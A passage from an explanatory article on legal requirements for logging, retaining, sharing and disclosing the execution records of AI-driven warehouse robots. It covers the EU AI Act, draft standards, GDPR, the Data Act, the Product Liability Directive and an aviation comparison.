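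Technical standards could supply the missing detail. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow the standard can presume that they meet the corresponding requirement. The draft standard for logging is prEN 18229-1. Mahale reports that it was in public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies collect comments, until 20 August 2026. He found no published reference to any harmonised standard under the Act as of early September. The Commission's request to the standards bodies gives little guidance, because it asks only for specifications that cover "all elements referred to in Article 12". As Mahale observes, this refers back to the Act, which leaves the detail to the standard. The draft may still contain a useful list of fields, but drafts at this stage are not public.

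ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, was also in draft in 2025. Following it will not by itself create a presumption of conformity in the EU.

The AI Act no longer covers machinery, but the amendment lets manufacturers rely on standards written for the Act until the Machinery Regulation has AI standards of its own. If the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 required a trace identifier, makers of warehouse robots could therefore follow that requirement as one accepted way to comply with the Machinery Regulation, but they would not have to.

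### Four companies, one trace

Suppose the robot in aisle 7 used a planning model in the cloud. Four companies might then hold parts of its trace.

| Company | What it holds | What an investigator lacks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Site operator | The supervisor's request, camera footage | Who asked for what |
| Integrator, which installed the robot and connected it to the warehouse software | Message translations, speed limits and restricted zones for the site | Whether a condition got lost on the way to the robot |
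| Robot maker | Maps, commands, wheel and bumper data | What the robot did, and on what evidence |
| Model provider | The model's full input and output, version and random values | Why the plan changed, and any chance of replaying it |

The AI Act does not make anyone responsible for the whole record. Mahale notes that Articles 19 and 26 cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Even if each company kept its own logs for the required six months, the investigator could end up with four files and no way to join them. The model provider could also delete its logs after 30 days, since it may not count as the provider of the robot's AI system.

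Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical case in which a firm's AI agent sends emails. For one email, the agent's log lacks the correlation identifier linking it to the approval records, and the approval server lost its log for that hour during a storage migration. The auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved the email, even though the agent's log is signed and intact. The paper's worksheet lists, for each record, the system that writes it and the department that exports it. A warehouse could make the same list before an accident, with a phone number for each entry.

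Mahale's L3 requirements include R10 on retention and R11 on custody. R11 requires either that one company be accountable for the complete trace, or that every company record a common key and the technical documentation name who holds which part. The trace identifier can serve as that key, provided that nobody restarts it at a company boundary without storing the old value. Mahale acknowledges that no provider can satisfy R11 alone.

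Contracts could fill part of this gap. The AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The European Union has now made breaches of this duty subject to fines. However, the article does not apply to machinery and is not among those that the Commission must carry over. A robot maker that wants the model provider's logs after an accident should therefore write the retention period and the identifier into the purchase contract.

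### Six months or ten years?

R10 would require companies to keep the execution record as long as the technical documentation. The periods now differ widely:

| Record | Minimum period | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a high-risk AI system | 10 years | AI Act, Article 18 |
| Interventions and versions of safety software | 5 years from each upload | Machinery Regulation |
| Safety-related decisions of self-evolving machines | 1 year | Machinery Regulation |
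| Event logs of a high-risk AI system | 6 months | AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 |

Mahale complains that the record of what a system did can disappear twenty times sooner than the description of how it was supposed to work. Six months is the minimum for keeping logs, and a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" could well be longer for a machine that can injure people. But a company that wants to delete early will treat the minimum as the rule. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and the responsible company, so the log may be gone long before they file.

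Keeping all the data for ten years would be expensive. For the robot in the earlier storage estimate, the motion data, commands and spans would come to 36.5 TB, and the saved camera and lidar clips to about 680 TB. A sensible version of R10 would keep the spans and commands for the full ten years, and the clips only for events in which somebody was hurt or might have been.

Images also raise privacy concerns. Article 19 lets data protection law override the six-month minimum, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping personal data longer than their purpose requires. A warehouse camera records every worker who walks past, nearly all of whom will never be in an accident. Mahale says he has not analysed how R10 fits with this limit. Keeping ten years of footage in case of a future claim would be hard to defend, but keeping 90 seconds around a collision should be much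 easier.

### Who can obtain the records?

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others can obtain it only with consent, with a court's permission or under one of a few exceptions, which include federal safety investigations. Part 563 requires carmakers to ensure that a tool for reading the recorder is commercially available. Neither rule covers the driving software's much larger log, which only the companies could read in the Tempe and San Francisco cases.

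Since September 2025, the EU Data Act has given users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. The user of a warehouse robot is the site operator, so the operator can request sensor data from the robot's maker. The right mostly covers raw and lightly processed data, so the parties could dispute whether it includes the outputs of the robot's planning software.

The injured worker is not the user, so her best route is the Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If she can show that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, and the directive's preamble gives the example of a product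 without the logging that the law requires. The Commission's new requirements for robots therefore matter for injury claims as well as for enforcement by the authorities.

Manufacturers worry that disclosure will reveal trade secrets, and a complete trace does contain much of their engineering. The AI Act requires authorities to maintain confidentiality, and courts can restrict who sees a document. These protections also keep information from everyone else, as with the blank pages in Exponent's public analysis of the Cruise crash. But investigators often need less than manufacturers fear. To establish that a robot used a map that was 0.6 seconds old, they need the map's version and timestamp but not the source code that built it.

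Companies and their employees may also fear supplying evidence against themselves, but the law gives them limited protection. In the United States, a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) that the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will. A log that a robot wrote before any suspicion arose would normally count as such material. An engineer whom investigators compel to explain the log has a stronger claim to protection.

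Aviation deals with this fear by separating the search for causes from the search for blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind international aviation rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. Countries must generally reserve cockpit voice recordings and witness statements for that purpose, unless an authority decides that the benefit of disclosing them outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, litigants may not use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Claimants and prosecutors can still gather their own evidence, and Arizona prosecutors charged the operator in the Tempe crash.

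Copying this arrangement for robots would require an investigator who does not punish anyone, as well as a rule about evidence. The NTSB cannot fine an airline, but the US workplace-safety regulator, which would usually investigate a warehouse accident, can fine the employer whose logs it has read. An employer or manufacturer worried about this can lawfully record less, as long as the law largely lets the company that designs the log decide what it contains.
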